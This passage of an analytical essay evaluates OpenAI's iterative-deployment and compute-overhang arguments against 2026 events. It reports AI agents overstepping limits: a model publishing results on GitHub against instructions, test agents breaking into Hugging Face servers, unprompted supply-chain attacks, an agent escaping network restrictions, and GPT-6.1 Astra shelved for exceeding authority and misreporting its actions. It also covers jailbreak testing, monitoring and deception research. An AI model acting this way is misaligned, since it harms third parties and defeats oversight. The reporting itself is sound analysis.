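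This case only partly supports the prediction that developers will fix faults before those faults do large harm. The fix was fast, but some people encountered the fault before then, and with 500 million users, even a rare bad outcome can affect many people in four days.

### A safeguard that improved from one release to the next

The best-measured improvement is in resistance to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as "High" in cyber capability under its Preparedness Framework, and it says it has strengthened its protections with each launch since. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September, refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, refused 59%.

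OpenAI chose these tests and reported the results itself. It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from releasing models. OpenAI credits new training techniques, and it found many of the earlier jailbreaks with automated attacks on its own systems, which a lab could run without releasing anything. The results show that a safeguard can improve a lot in two months, but they are weaker evidence that the improvement required a public release.

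Learning to prevent one failure may also do little to prevent the next. After an accident in July, OpenAI built a test to see whether a model facing very hard tasks would attack the systems around it instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards OpenAI puts on its products, tried to do so in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, looked at a related fault and found the opposite trend. It tested whether models would carry out supply-chain attacks, which means slipping malicious code into software that other people rely on, when nobody had asked them to. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the figures for three successive OpenAI models were:

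| Model | Simulated runs with a completed attack |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% (in a smaller set of tests) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |

AISI ran these tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and said the models may have behaved differently because they suspected they were in a simulation. The figures are for completed attacks, so part of the increase may reflect greater skill rather than greater willingness.

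Still, AISI's figures support the prediction that faults show up in weaker models first, since GPT-5.6 Sol already had this one at a low rate. But the rate was more than four times as high in OpenAI's next flagship, so the figures don't support the hope that developers will remove a fault before it gets worse. OpenAI was calling that flagship its most aligned model to date, based on its own tests.

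### Failures that weaker models had not shown

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that in the spring of 2026 the company gave some of its staff access to an unreleased model that could work on a problem for very long periods. Earlier models had stopped when they met a technical barrier, but this one often kept looking for a way round it. Once, staff told it to post some results only in the company's internal chat, but it published them on the public site GitHub instead. OpenAI quickly took the post down, but outsiders had already seen the method and later used it in their own work.

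OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of single actions, and later let staff use the model again. When it then replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misbehaviour. OpenAI gave no figure, and it judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor.

This is a sensible way to handle a new model, but the case fits poorly with the prediction about weaker models. The fault came from persistence, which those models didn't have, so their users could hardly have discovered it. Trager's condition that releases differ only slightly did not hold here.

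OpenAI said that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". This uses the term more broadly than in 2023, when it meant that the public would experience the technology and adapt to it. In this case, the company learned from its own employees, and the public read about it afterwards.

### Harm from models that nobody had released

OpenAI published that account on 20 July 2026. The same day, its investigators linked OpenAI's own agents to a break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

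The break-in took place between 11 and 13 July, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could carry out cyberattacks. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into systems belonging to a customer of Modal, another cloud company, and read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the events didn't affect its customers' data.

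A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general sale days earlier, played a smaller part and was tested without the protections that customers' copies have. Axios reports that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta said their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. Because at least three developers had such accidents, carelessness at one company is unlikely to explain them.

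Gradual release couldn't have exposed the faults of a research model that was never released to users. But OpenAI had already developed protections for its released products that would probably have helped. It later found that running models with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems. It also believes that the full set of product safeguards it had at the time would have prevented the breach. These are OpenAI's own findings, made in hindsight. The company had not applied those safeguards to its own research tests, which were meant to show what the models could do.

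OpenAI also missed warnings inside the company. In late May, a team saw an agent getting internet access it wasn't supposed to have. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research for an independent review, but Fortune (2026) reports that the request covered only events between 7 and 13 July, so the reviewers were not asked to examine why OpenAI had let the earlier warnings pass.

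After the breach, OpenAI set a stricter rule for the most severe alerts. Staff should stop the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. That was much faster than the three weeks between the June alert and the July investigation, but well over the 30-minute limit, if OpenAI counted the alert as severe. OpenAI's monitors depend partly on reading a model's written reasoning, which may become less informative in future models.

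The 2023 essay suggested that "at some point" labs might need an independent review before starting to train a new system, and by the summer of 2026 that point had arguably passed.

### How far behind is the public?

Companies rarely announce when they start using a model internally, so outsiders have to estimate the gap between internal use and public release from dates disclosed for other reasons. For example, the public knows that OpenAI was testing a model from the Astra family on 19 July only because the accident report mentioned it.

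| Model | In use or under test inside the company | Public release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | June 2026, after a staged release | About 4 months |
| OpenAI's long-running research model | By about May 2026 | None by 20 July | At least 2 months |
| GPT-6 Astra | A model of the same family by 19 July 2026 | From 3 September, without its full cyber abilities | At least 6 weeks |
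| GPT-6.1 Astra | By 28 September 2026 | Shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November | At least 7 weeks |

Most of these are minimum gaps. A delay of a few weeks is normal because labs need time to test a model before releasing it. How far behind a delay leaves the public depends on how much models can improve in that time. thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, quotes the economist Samuel Hammond, who wrote in the summer of 2026 that an advance like the one from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 took three to six months. By that measure, a four-month gap puts the public roughly one such advance behind.

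If AI systems take over AI research completely, Hammond expects an advance of that size at least every 24 hours. He suspects that most new models would be "private by default" by then. His timing comes partly from drawing a straight line through past release dates, which is a poor way to forecast. But he is right that a fixed delay before release leaves the public further behind as progress speeds up. If models improved ten times as fast, a six-week delay would leave the public as far behind as a delay of more than a year does now.

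Some abilities never reach the public. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI gave Astra's full cyber capabilities only to a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure. OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Giving defenders a head start is sensible, and much safer than giving everyone the same tools, but most people can then learn about those abilities only from what OpenAI and its testers choose to publish.

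Under iterative deployment, a developer is supposed to let the public see what it has, but also to hold back models that are too dangerous to release. These aims conflict more as models become more dangerous. Information could partly replace direct experience. The 2023 essay called for independent audits before releases and for governments to have insight into large training runs, which would let some outsiders learn about a model too dangerous to sell.

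### What institutions did with the time

The prediction that institutions would adapt is at least partly right. AISI, which tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, did not exist when OpenAI published its essay in 2023, and several legislatures have passed AI laws since then.

But they adapt more slowly than labs release models. Illinois won't require its audits until 2028, while OpenAI went from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra in less than eleven weeks. Hammond thinks society was already falling behind by the summer. As examples, he said that METR could no longer measure how long the best models can work by themselves, and that cyber defenders had only a short time to prepare before anyone could download a model as capable as Mythos.

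Much of the official response in 2026 also had little to do with people's experience of released models. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face breach, and other states asked the company to preserve documents. The states were responding to an accident in a private test, which they knew about because OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed it. If governments learn mainly from accidents, prompt disclosure may do more than early release to help them adapt.

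### Was holding back always part of the plan?

OpenAI's first well-known decision to hold back a model was about GPT-2, in February 2019. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs but often drifted into nonsense. OpenAI worried about misuse, so it initially let only a few news outlets try a demonstration version. It then released part of the model, and the full version months later. Some critics thought the staged release was a publicity stunt.

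In 2025, OpenAI attributed this decision to a view it no longer held. It said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, so it had treated weak systems with "outsized caution". It now saw AGI as one point in a series of ever more useful systems, and wrote that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety" because the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, said the company was rewriting history. He argued that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, because OpenAI had put the model out in stages and shared what it learned at each one. He wrote that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden jump. He was more worried about the burden of proof that the new text seemed to set up, where anyone with a concern would need overwhelming evidence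 of imminent danger, and without it the company would "just keep shipping".

OpenAI's passage about GPT-2 exists in two versions. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by thezvi, quotes one that calls the company's old level of caution "disproportionate" to the power of its systems. The version on OpenAI's website uses "outsized" instead and adds that safety lessons came from this caution. That wording is a little more favorable to the people who had been cautious, but it doesn't address Brundage's claim that their reasons had nothing to do with a sudden jump.

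OpenAI's best reply is that gradual release was always meant to include holding back. The same 2025 document allows for restricting a risky model to trusted users, or for releasing only the tools and technologies the model develops. Brundage, in his account of GPT-2, agrees that holding back was part of the method from the start. This policy is sensible, but it fits any decision OpenAI makes unless the company says in advance which results would make it withhold a model.

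#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out some of this in advance. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, the first model to receive that rating from the company. The rating meant that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In August, when OpenAI had said only that Astra might reach this level, Senator Bernie Sanders reminded the company of its 2025 promise to "halt further development" if a model did so, until it had strong safeguards.

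By then, OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It decided that its new safeguards made the risk low enough and started the rollout on 3 September. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said that a limited set of organisations would get the model that day and all paying ChatGPT users would get it "over the coming days".

OpenAI warned that its extra checks on Astra would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. But restricting the model's cyber abilities also suited OpenAI's business. Fortune reports that the company sees selling its models for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue, so giving selected customers controlled access is a way to make money as well as a precaution. OpenAI itself decided both that the model was dangerous and that the safeguards were good enough.

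#### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision about its next model is better evidence. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on 28 September, the day before its developer conference, it said it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised and for telling them what it had done, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

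Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* adds that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks. It was less likely to give up early, a fault OpenAI calls "laziness", but also more likely to carry on without asking permission. Jain said OpenAI found it difficult to balance the two.

A company with purely commercial motives might also have blocked the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. Businesses don't want an agent that oversteps its instructions and then misreports what it did, and OpenAI was already under investigation over the Hugging Face breach. But OpenAI had faced a similar choice in April 2025, when GPT-4o had good results but there were doubts about its behaviour, and it launched the model. After that failure, OpenAI promised to let bad behaviour block a launch, and 17 months later it did. The earlier mistake may not have caused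 the later decision, because the evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra was also much stronger than a few testers' impressions of GPT-4o. Still, this is the best sign in the record that a lesson from a released model changed what OpenAI did with a more powerful one.

#### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as the company's new frontier model. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that the new model became available the same day in ChatGPT Work, in the coding tool Codex and to outside developers. This time OpenAI didn't start with a limited set of organisations. The company had thus changed its plans for one model but kept its practice of releasing a stronger one every few months. If AISI repeated its supply-chain test on GPT-6.2 Astra, the result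 would help show whether OpenAI had used the extra weeks to correct the tendency to overstep.

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, citing misuse and models exceeding their authority. It didn't cite the "unsafe race" that had also worried it in 2023. ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6.2 Astra」発表 表計算やスライドに強いシゴデキAI* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter limits on risky cyber requests than its predecessors. The model is also the first OpenAI has released to the public that it rates "High" for self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research.

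## Did building sooner prevent a sudden jump later?

OpenAI's reason for hurrying to build a technology it feared was the overhang argument. This is separate from the case for releasing models step by step, which is about how to introduce AI and doesn't explain the hurry. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" would be safest, partly because starting early would leave "less of a compute overhang" and so make progress beyond AGI slower.

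The claim that building sooner prevents a sudden jump later is the only one of the labs' reasons that treats speed itself as a safety measure. If it is wrong, hurrying did not improve safety and took away years that researchers and governments could have used to prepare.

### How waiting could store up a jump

A new model's strength depends mainly on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the training methods use that power. Chips and training methods would both keep improving for a while even if every lab stopped training larger models, because chipmakers would still have other customers and researchers would still be looking for better methods. When the halt ended, the first lab to resume could skip several sizes of model and train a much larger one. Nobody would have studied the sizes in between, and governments would have had no time to react to them.

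An overhang can also consist of undiscovered improvements to algorithms. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guessed at OpenAI's reasoning by imagining an AI somewhat smarter than any human. If researchers have already found the easy improvements, that AI can get much smarter only with more computing power. Someone who has just spent $100 million on computers needs time to raise $1 billion for bigger ones, and other people will notice the order. But if researchers haven't found the easy improvements, the AI could find them itself and become far smarter on the computers it already has.

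The argument also assumes that a year spent with powerful models is worth more than a year spent before they exist. Its supporters expect most useful safety work and regulation to come when there is something dangerous to study. They can accept that starting late and then progressing slowly would be even safer, but they think a late start makes slow progress less likely, both because of the overhang and because more companies, in more countries, would by then have to agree to slow down.

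Alexander was sceptical because the plan gives up time now for a chance of more time later, and it works only if the same companies start behaving responsibly when the stakes rise. Alignment researchers told him that they already had as much work as they could handle with existing models. Amodei has since said nearly the opposite, that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. If he is right, OpenAI gave up little by hurrying then, but it still has to show that hurrying made capabilities grow more slowly later.

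### A two-year halt in numbers

Suppose every lab stops training larger models for two years and then resumes. How much could have built up? The answer depends on four growth rates, all of them assumptions:

- Without a halt, the computing power in the largest training runs grows 5 times a year.
- Better algorithms make the same computing power go 3 times as far each year.
- If companies stop buying chips, the computing power that a dollar buys still improves 1.4 times a year.
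- Without large training runs, algorithms advance at half speed. On a scale of multiplication, half of a threefold gain is √3, or about 1.73 times a year.

Growth in effective computing power is the gain in computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Without a halt, effective computing power grows gradually, by 5 × 3 = 15 times a year, or 225 times over two years. If training is halted, the growth that builds up in the meantime becomes available when training resumes.

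| What happens during the halt | Gain in computing power | Gain from algorithms | Stored jump | Equivalent in normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip buying stops, algorithms at half speed | 1.96x | 3x | About 6x | 8 months |
| Chip buying stops, algorithms at full speed | 1.96x | 9x | About 18x | 13 months |
| Chip stocks grow 5x a year, algorithms at half speed | 25x | 3x | 75x | 19 months |
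| Chip stocks grow 5x a year, algorithms at full speed | 25x | 9x | 225x | 24 months |

In the first case, eight months' worth of progress arrives at once, but the halt still delays AI by 16 months. In the third, 19 months' worth arrives at once and the halt delays AI by only five months. Continued chip buying makes the jump about 13 times as large, while full-speed research on algorithms makes it 3 times as large. The danger of a halt therefore depends much more on whether companies keep buying chips than on how much their algorithms improve.

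Fivefold growth is on the high side. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites a long-run trend since the early 2010s of doubling about every six months, or fourfold growth a year. With fourfold growth, the third case gives 48 times instead of 75.

The half-speed assumption is harder to judge. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) catalogued past algorithmic improvements and calculated how many would fit under various limits on computing power. It concluded that such limits alone were unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, which supports the rows that assume full-speed research. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "meaningful algorithmic progress tends to correlate with access to compute". Both views can be right if researchers can test an idea on a small computer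 but need a large one to discover which ideas matter.

#### Could a lab use all of it at once?

The calculation assumes that a lab can turn everything it has stored into a stronger model. In *Cruxes for overhang*, AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI might develop, compares two simple pictures of what happens after a halt. In one, progress catches up with where it would have been. In the other, it resumes at the old rate from where it stopped, so a two-year halt delays everything by two years. The group expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the two.

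Labs would probably not catch up fully after a halt, because they learn from each training run. A very large run goes better if the lab did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. Stronger models also help labs make further progress by bringing in revenue, attracting researchers and speeding up research. A halt interrupts all of this, so the jumps in the table are closer to upper limits than to forecasts.

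A halt would lead to a sudden jump only if it also ended suddenly or someone evaded it. A rule that raised the permitted size of training runs a little each year would spread out the growth that had built up during the halt.

#### Would companies keep buying chips?

*Against argument from overhang risk*, an essay drafted in August 2023, argues that a pause would reduce demand for all the inputs to AI progress. Companies would invest less in chip design and production, build less infrastructure and hire fewer researchers. Some of the missing work has to happen in sequence, so catching up might take nearly as long as the work would have taken without a pause. The essay also points out that an overhang leaves safety researchers with less time only if labs use it up much faster than they would otherwise have advanced through the same range of capability.

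With the assumptions in the table above, a three-year halt in which chip buying stops would lead to a jump of only about 14 times. A commenter on the essay calculated a far larger jump after a three-year pause. In that calculation, three new generations of Nvidia chips, each four times as good as the last, would make a run of equal cost 64 times larger. Algorithms would contribute at least another factor of 64, for 4,096, and companies willing to double their budgets every year would raise the total to about 32,000. But Nvidia had released the two cards behind the fourfold figure about two years apart, so three generations would take closer to six years than three.

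Other commenters made a better objection, that companies need chips to run existing models as well as to train new ones, and any realistic pause would probably limit only the largest training runs. This seems right for a short halt in 2026, when running models for customers is a large business.

Long construction times would also limit a jump after a halt, because companies that had stopped building could not quickly make up for it. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that data centres needing more than a gigawatt of power usually take years to build. It gives two years for Crusoe's campus in Abilene, Texas, and four to five for Meta's Hyperion. Significantly upgrading a chip factory takes about two years. But if a halt began tomorrow, many sites would already be under construction, and their owners would probably finish them. The stock of chips could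 grow through most of a two-year halt before lower demand had much effect.

### Has progress been smooth?

If OpenAI was right and acted on its argument, three things should follow. Progress should be fairly smooth while labs keep building. A company worried about an overhang should avoid adding to the stock of chips that could make a sudden jump possible. And when someone halts, a jump should follow.

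Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many test results into one score, its Capabilities Index. Epoch AI reported in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. The index also shows step increases when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models work through a problem at length before answering, and developers train them with large amounts of reinforcement learning.

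METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete half the time, in the hours a skilled person would need. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later estimates by others put the recent doubling time nearer four months. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by spring 2026, so a jump beyond it could go unnoticed.

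Progress sped up, with some steps along the way, but it shows no sudden leap on the scale of the table's larger figures. This weakly supports OpenAI's argument. Progress would also look fairly smooth if overhangs were harmless or didn't exist, as long as the labs kept training bigger models, because nobody would have stopped long enough for anything to build up. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

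The reasoning models are more informative. Pachocki writes that in mid-2023 OpenAI saw the first results that convinced it this approach would scale. By then OpenAI had been building as fast as it could for years, partly so that progress would come in manageable steps, but a new training method still revealed a great deal of unused potential in the existing approach. Building early had therefore not used up all the easy improvements, which the argument about algorithms requires it to do. Pachocki expects the systems of the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude".

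OpenAI can reply that the jump would have been larger if researchers had found the method in 2030, with far more chips available. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what would have happened. In making this reply, OpenAI would also concede that a lab can build at full speed and still get jumps. Progress has also been getting faster recently, whereas starting early was supposed to make it slow. Someone who thinks that the period of slow progress begins only with AGI, and that AGI has not arrived, can still say that this period lies ahead.

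### Buying more chips

If stored computing power makes a sudden jump more dangerous, a company worried about this should be reluctant to speed up chip production. In February 2024, a year after the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was in talks with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, to raise up to $7 trillion for chips and AI. Fortune (2024) calculated that this was 13 times the value of all chips sold worldwide in 2023. Altman did not confirm the figure in the posts that followed, but he had written that the world needed more chip factories, energy and data centres "than people are currently planning to build". He called such infrastructure crucial to economic competitiveness, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet*.

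The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out the contradiction in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. He predicted that Altman would not raise $7 trillion, but noted that even 1% of that would nearly double the previous year's spending on chipmaking equipment. If training a human-level system takes almost all the computing power anyone can get, a shortage of chips limits how fast its successors can improve. More chips remove that limit, and Lovely argued that they do so "without any necessary increase in understanding". He asked Altman to say whether he had changed his mind about overhangs.

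OpenAI's plans kept growing. In October 2025 Altman said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing capacity, at a total cost of about $1.4 trillion over the years. He wanted eventually to add a gigawatt every week, a rate that would add another 30 gigawatts in about seven months.

Asked why OpenAI didn't expand more gradually, Altman said that large projects take years to build and that demand already exceeded supply. CIOL reports that he thought too little computing power was a bigger and more likely risk to OpenAI than too much, and that he pointed to delayed features and limits on how much customers could use.

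This suggests OpenAI's best reply to Lovely. An overhang is *unused* potential, and a company with a queue of customers has no idle chips. OpenAI uses new chips as soon as it buys them, so the added computing power goes into slightly better models and more service, which people can see and adapt to. By this reasoning, a large stock of chips already in use is safer than a small idle stock that is suddenly put to use after a discovery.

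The reply works while everyone keeps building, but chips already in use can be reassigned. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a lab spends 50% of its computing power on making models more capable, 5% on safety research and the remaining 45% on customers. If it moved the customers' entire share to capability research, it would have 1.9 times as much computing power for that research without buying any more chips. An AI able to do research would also have more machines to run on. How fast capability then rises depends on the total stock of chips when such an AI appears, and OpenAI's purchases increase that stock.

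OpenAI's wish to stay at the frontier is a simpler explanation for the purchases. Pachocki writes that OpenAI concluded around 2017 that progress depends on computing power, and sought far more of it than planned because it believed this was the only way to be at the frontier. That was about six years before OpenAI published the overhang argument. The wish to stay at the frontier predicts the chip buying of 2024 and 2025, whereas the overhang argument alone predicts restraint. OpenAI may have held both reasons, but it acted on the older one when they conflicted.

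The labs' success has also weakened a premise of the argument's simplest form, that chips will improve and accumulate whatever AI companies do. AI companies are now among the chip industry's most important customers, and their spending pays for new designs, factories and data centres. Had they waited, the stock of chips would probably be smaller today. By starting early, they used up some of the existing overhang but also paid for a much larger supply of chips.

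### What other technologies did after a pause

No frontier lab has paused for long enough to show whether a sudden jump follows. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks. If growth is 15-fold a year, a one-month pause would build up only about 25% growth, even if everything else continued at full speed. That would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary difference between two models.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for such jumps in several hundred graphs, drawn from a database of 135 technologies and 21 case studies of technological progress. It found no good example of a technology that fell behind its steady trend because of an outside event, then grew rapidly back to it as people took advantage of better inputs.

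The closest case was the land speed record. Cars got steadily faster until 1939, when the war diverted industry. Apart from one record in 1947, there was little progress until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, and once a jet-powered car broke the record, speeds rose very quickly for two years, but they never quite returned to the old trend before progress stopped again. The study notes that few people spent much money on the record. With more at stake, someone might have put a jet engine in a car earlier.

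Progress in optical cables paused because the next generation depended on three changes working at the same time, and then it quickly returned to trend. On a graph, this looks even more like an overhang, but because the cause was technical, it resembles the arrival of reasoning models more than a ban.

The study also considered bans that governments or scientists had reversed. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper, though the study found no data on production costs. Scientists stopped all experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and replaced the halt with strict guidelines a year later, and some restrictions remain. People could have predicted an overhang in nuclear power but didn't. Supporters of nuclear power say that lighter regulation could make plants ten times cheaper to build, whereas extending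 the 1960s trend to the present would make them about a million times cheaper.

AI Impacts suggests several reasons why such jumps are rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. A ban drives away investors and skilled people, who may not return. And when an industry stops buying an input, suppliers have less reason to improve it. This last reason doesn't apply to racing cars, which make up almost none of the market for jet engines. It applies partly to AI, because labs buy a large share of the most advanced chips, but other uses would sustain some of the demand.

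One commenter on AI Impacts' blog countered that most technologies are limited by research on the technology itself, whereas AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper in any case. Another, discussing *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* on the forum LessWrong, proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty restricted them between the wars, and the commenter claimed that growth of nearly ten times in four years followed. But a world war would have expanded navies with or without an earlier treaty. The example may be more useful for showing how countries behaved under the limits. By the commenter's account, the United States built better ships within them, Britain used a loophole, Italy misreported weights and Japan eventually left.

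The study is good evidence that a pause doesn't normally lead to a jump. It is weaker evidence that AI progress wouldn't jump after a pause, because it doesn't report how many of its graphs included an outside interruption, so there may be few real tests. It concludes that an overhang is plausible and worth worrying about, but that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate.

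### The argument when labs want to slow down

In 2023, people outside OpenAI also used the overhang to oppose a pause. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that a pause would make a few AIs more likely to suddenly become much more capable, concentrating "immense power in their hands". By autumn 2026, no frontier lab seems to have been making this argument publicly. Amodei was asking for a slower pace, and OpenAI's November essay on human control did not mention the overhang.

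By the time of Pachocki's September essay, another argument had replaced it. He thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI, for example by securing important computer systems before attackers get equally good models. He also writes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common. Anyone who still believed that delay leads to a dangerous jump later would have to explain why these slowdowns wouldn't cause one, and Pachocki doesn't discuss this.

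Gan's models suggest how labs that wait might avoid a sudden jump. Computing power keeps growing while a lab waits, so a lab that restarts a year late can follow its original schedule exactly while using an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and spend the difference on safety research. In his scenario, such a plan cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Those figures rest on a forecasting group's judgements and on assumptions about how productive safety research is, so they are no guide to the real risk. The arithmetic about computing power is sounder, and it shows that chips stored up during the wait need not produce a jump. But they make one possible, so something has to keep the lab from using more than the smaller share.

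A pause is harder to sustain between rival countries. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) imagines a leading country and a follower six months behind agreeing to pause. At first, the follower would need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years of growing chip stocks, it would need only 5.74 months, even though neither side's models had improved. The leader would have less time to notice and respond, and the agreement would need more and more monitoring. In Gan's main example, both countries have good reason to keep the agreement for almost 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to nearly 32 months.

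OpenAI suggested in its 2023 essay that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power "used for creating new models". This would slow the growth of training runs, but companies could keep filling data centres. Unless the limit also covered chip purchases, it could create the overhang that Altman wanted to avoid.

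## Does safety research need a lab at the frontier?

A company worried about speeding up AI could have studied other companies' models instead of building its own. Anthropic rejected that option in 2023 because it believed that useful safety research had to use the most capable models. Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group there, gave his own view in *The Checklist* (2024). He wrote that staying close to the frontier was "perhaps our top priority" until AI could replace people in any remote job, provided the company kept to its safety rules. He thought Anthropic would lose most of its chance to contribute if it ran short of computing power, botched a major training run or missed an important new method.

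### Existence, access and employment

The argument can mean three different things:

- The existence claim is that some safety problems appear only in very capable models, so someone has to build such models before anyone can study them.
- The access claim is that safety researchers have to be able to use those models, and sometimes to retrain them or look inside them.
- The employer claim is that researchers can get this access only by working for the company that builds the models.

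Only the employer claim gives a worried person a reason to found or run a frontier company. If the existence claim is true and other companies are building the models anyway, researchers can wait for those models. If researchers need access, a company can grant it to outsiders, as Anthropic did with its embedded evaluators.

Even the employer claim doesn't fully explain why Anthropic exists. Its founding team had led the training of GPT-3 at OpenAI, so they already worked for a frontier developer. They must also have thought that OpenAI wouldn't support the right research or wouldn't act on it. The employer claim is a reason to build models, but not to sell them. Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first prioritized using it for safety research over releasing it.

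In a 2023 footnote, Anthropic supported the employer claim by pointing to interpretability, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which researchers couldn't do with rented access to a model. Anyone can now do all three on open models, whose developers publish the weights, and OpenAI has let customers fine-tune some of its closed models. The footnote still applies to the best closed models, especially before their release.

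Amodei later took the view that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much about alignment from them. This supports the existence claim, but it also suggests that Anthropic's early years near the frontier did more to prepare it for later research than to produce research results.

### What the claims predict

If the employer claim is right, most important safety results should come from frontier companies, and outsiders shouldn't be able to reproduce them on older or open models. Counting results is a weak test because frontier companies pay well, employ many leading researchers and own the computers, so they would produce a large share of the results even if a modest model were enough for the work. Reproduction is a better test because it helps separate the effect of using a frontier model from the effect of having more money.

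All three claims also depend on the research producing useful results. If frontier labs are learning what they need to know, safety should at least keep up with capability. If safety falls behind, that weakens the case for being at the frontier, though keeping up wouldn't show that researchers need a frontier employer.

Anthropic never thought all safety research needed the largest models. In 2023 it planned to study deception by deliberately training it into small models too weak to be dangerous, and it did not plan to do such work on models capable of serious harm. That summer, a Vox reporter watched Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger plan such an experiment on a version of Claude. The model would have a goal that users knew about and a hidden goal of saying "paperclip" as often as possible, and the team would test whether ordinary training removed the deception. Anthropic also hoped to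 predict when such tendencies would become dangerous by measuring how they change with a model's size, which requires a range of models, including some large ones.

### When the model does the research

By 2026, labs were using frontier models to do safety research as well as studying them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) examines whether AI can help alignment research keep up with AI progress. In its experiment, AI agents worked on how to train a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Humans will face a similar problem if they have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. An unofficial summary, *Anthropic's Automated Alignment Researchers*, reports that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% of the performance gap in five days for $18,000, while two human experts recovered 23% in seven days.

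A larger study followed in August. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten known faults, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small open model to show the fault less. Each agent read earlier research, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. It then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and sent it to a separate program for scoring. Each agent repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

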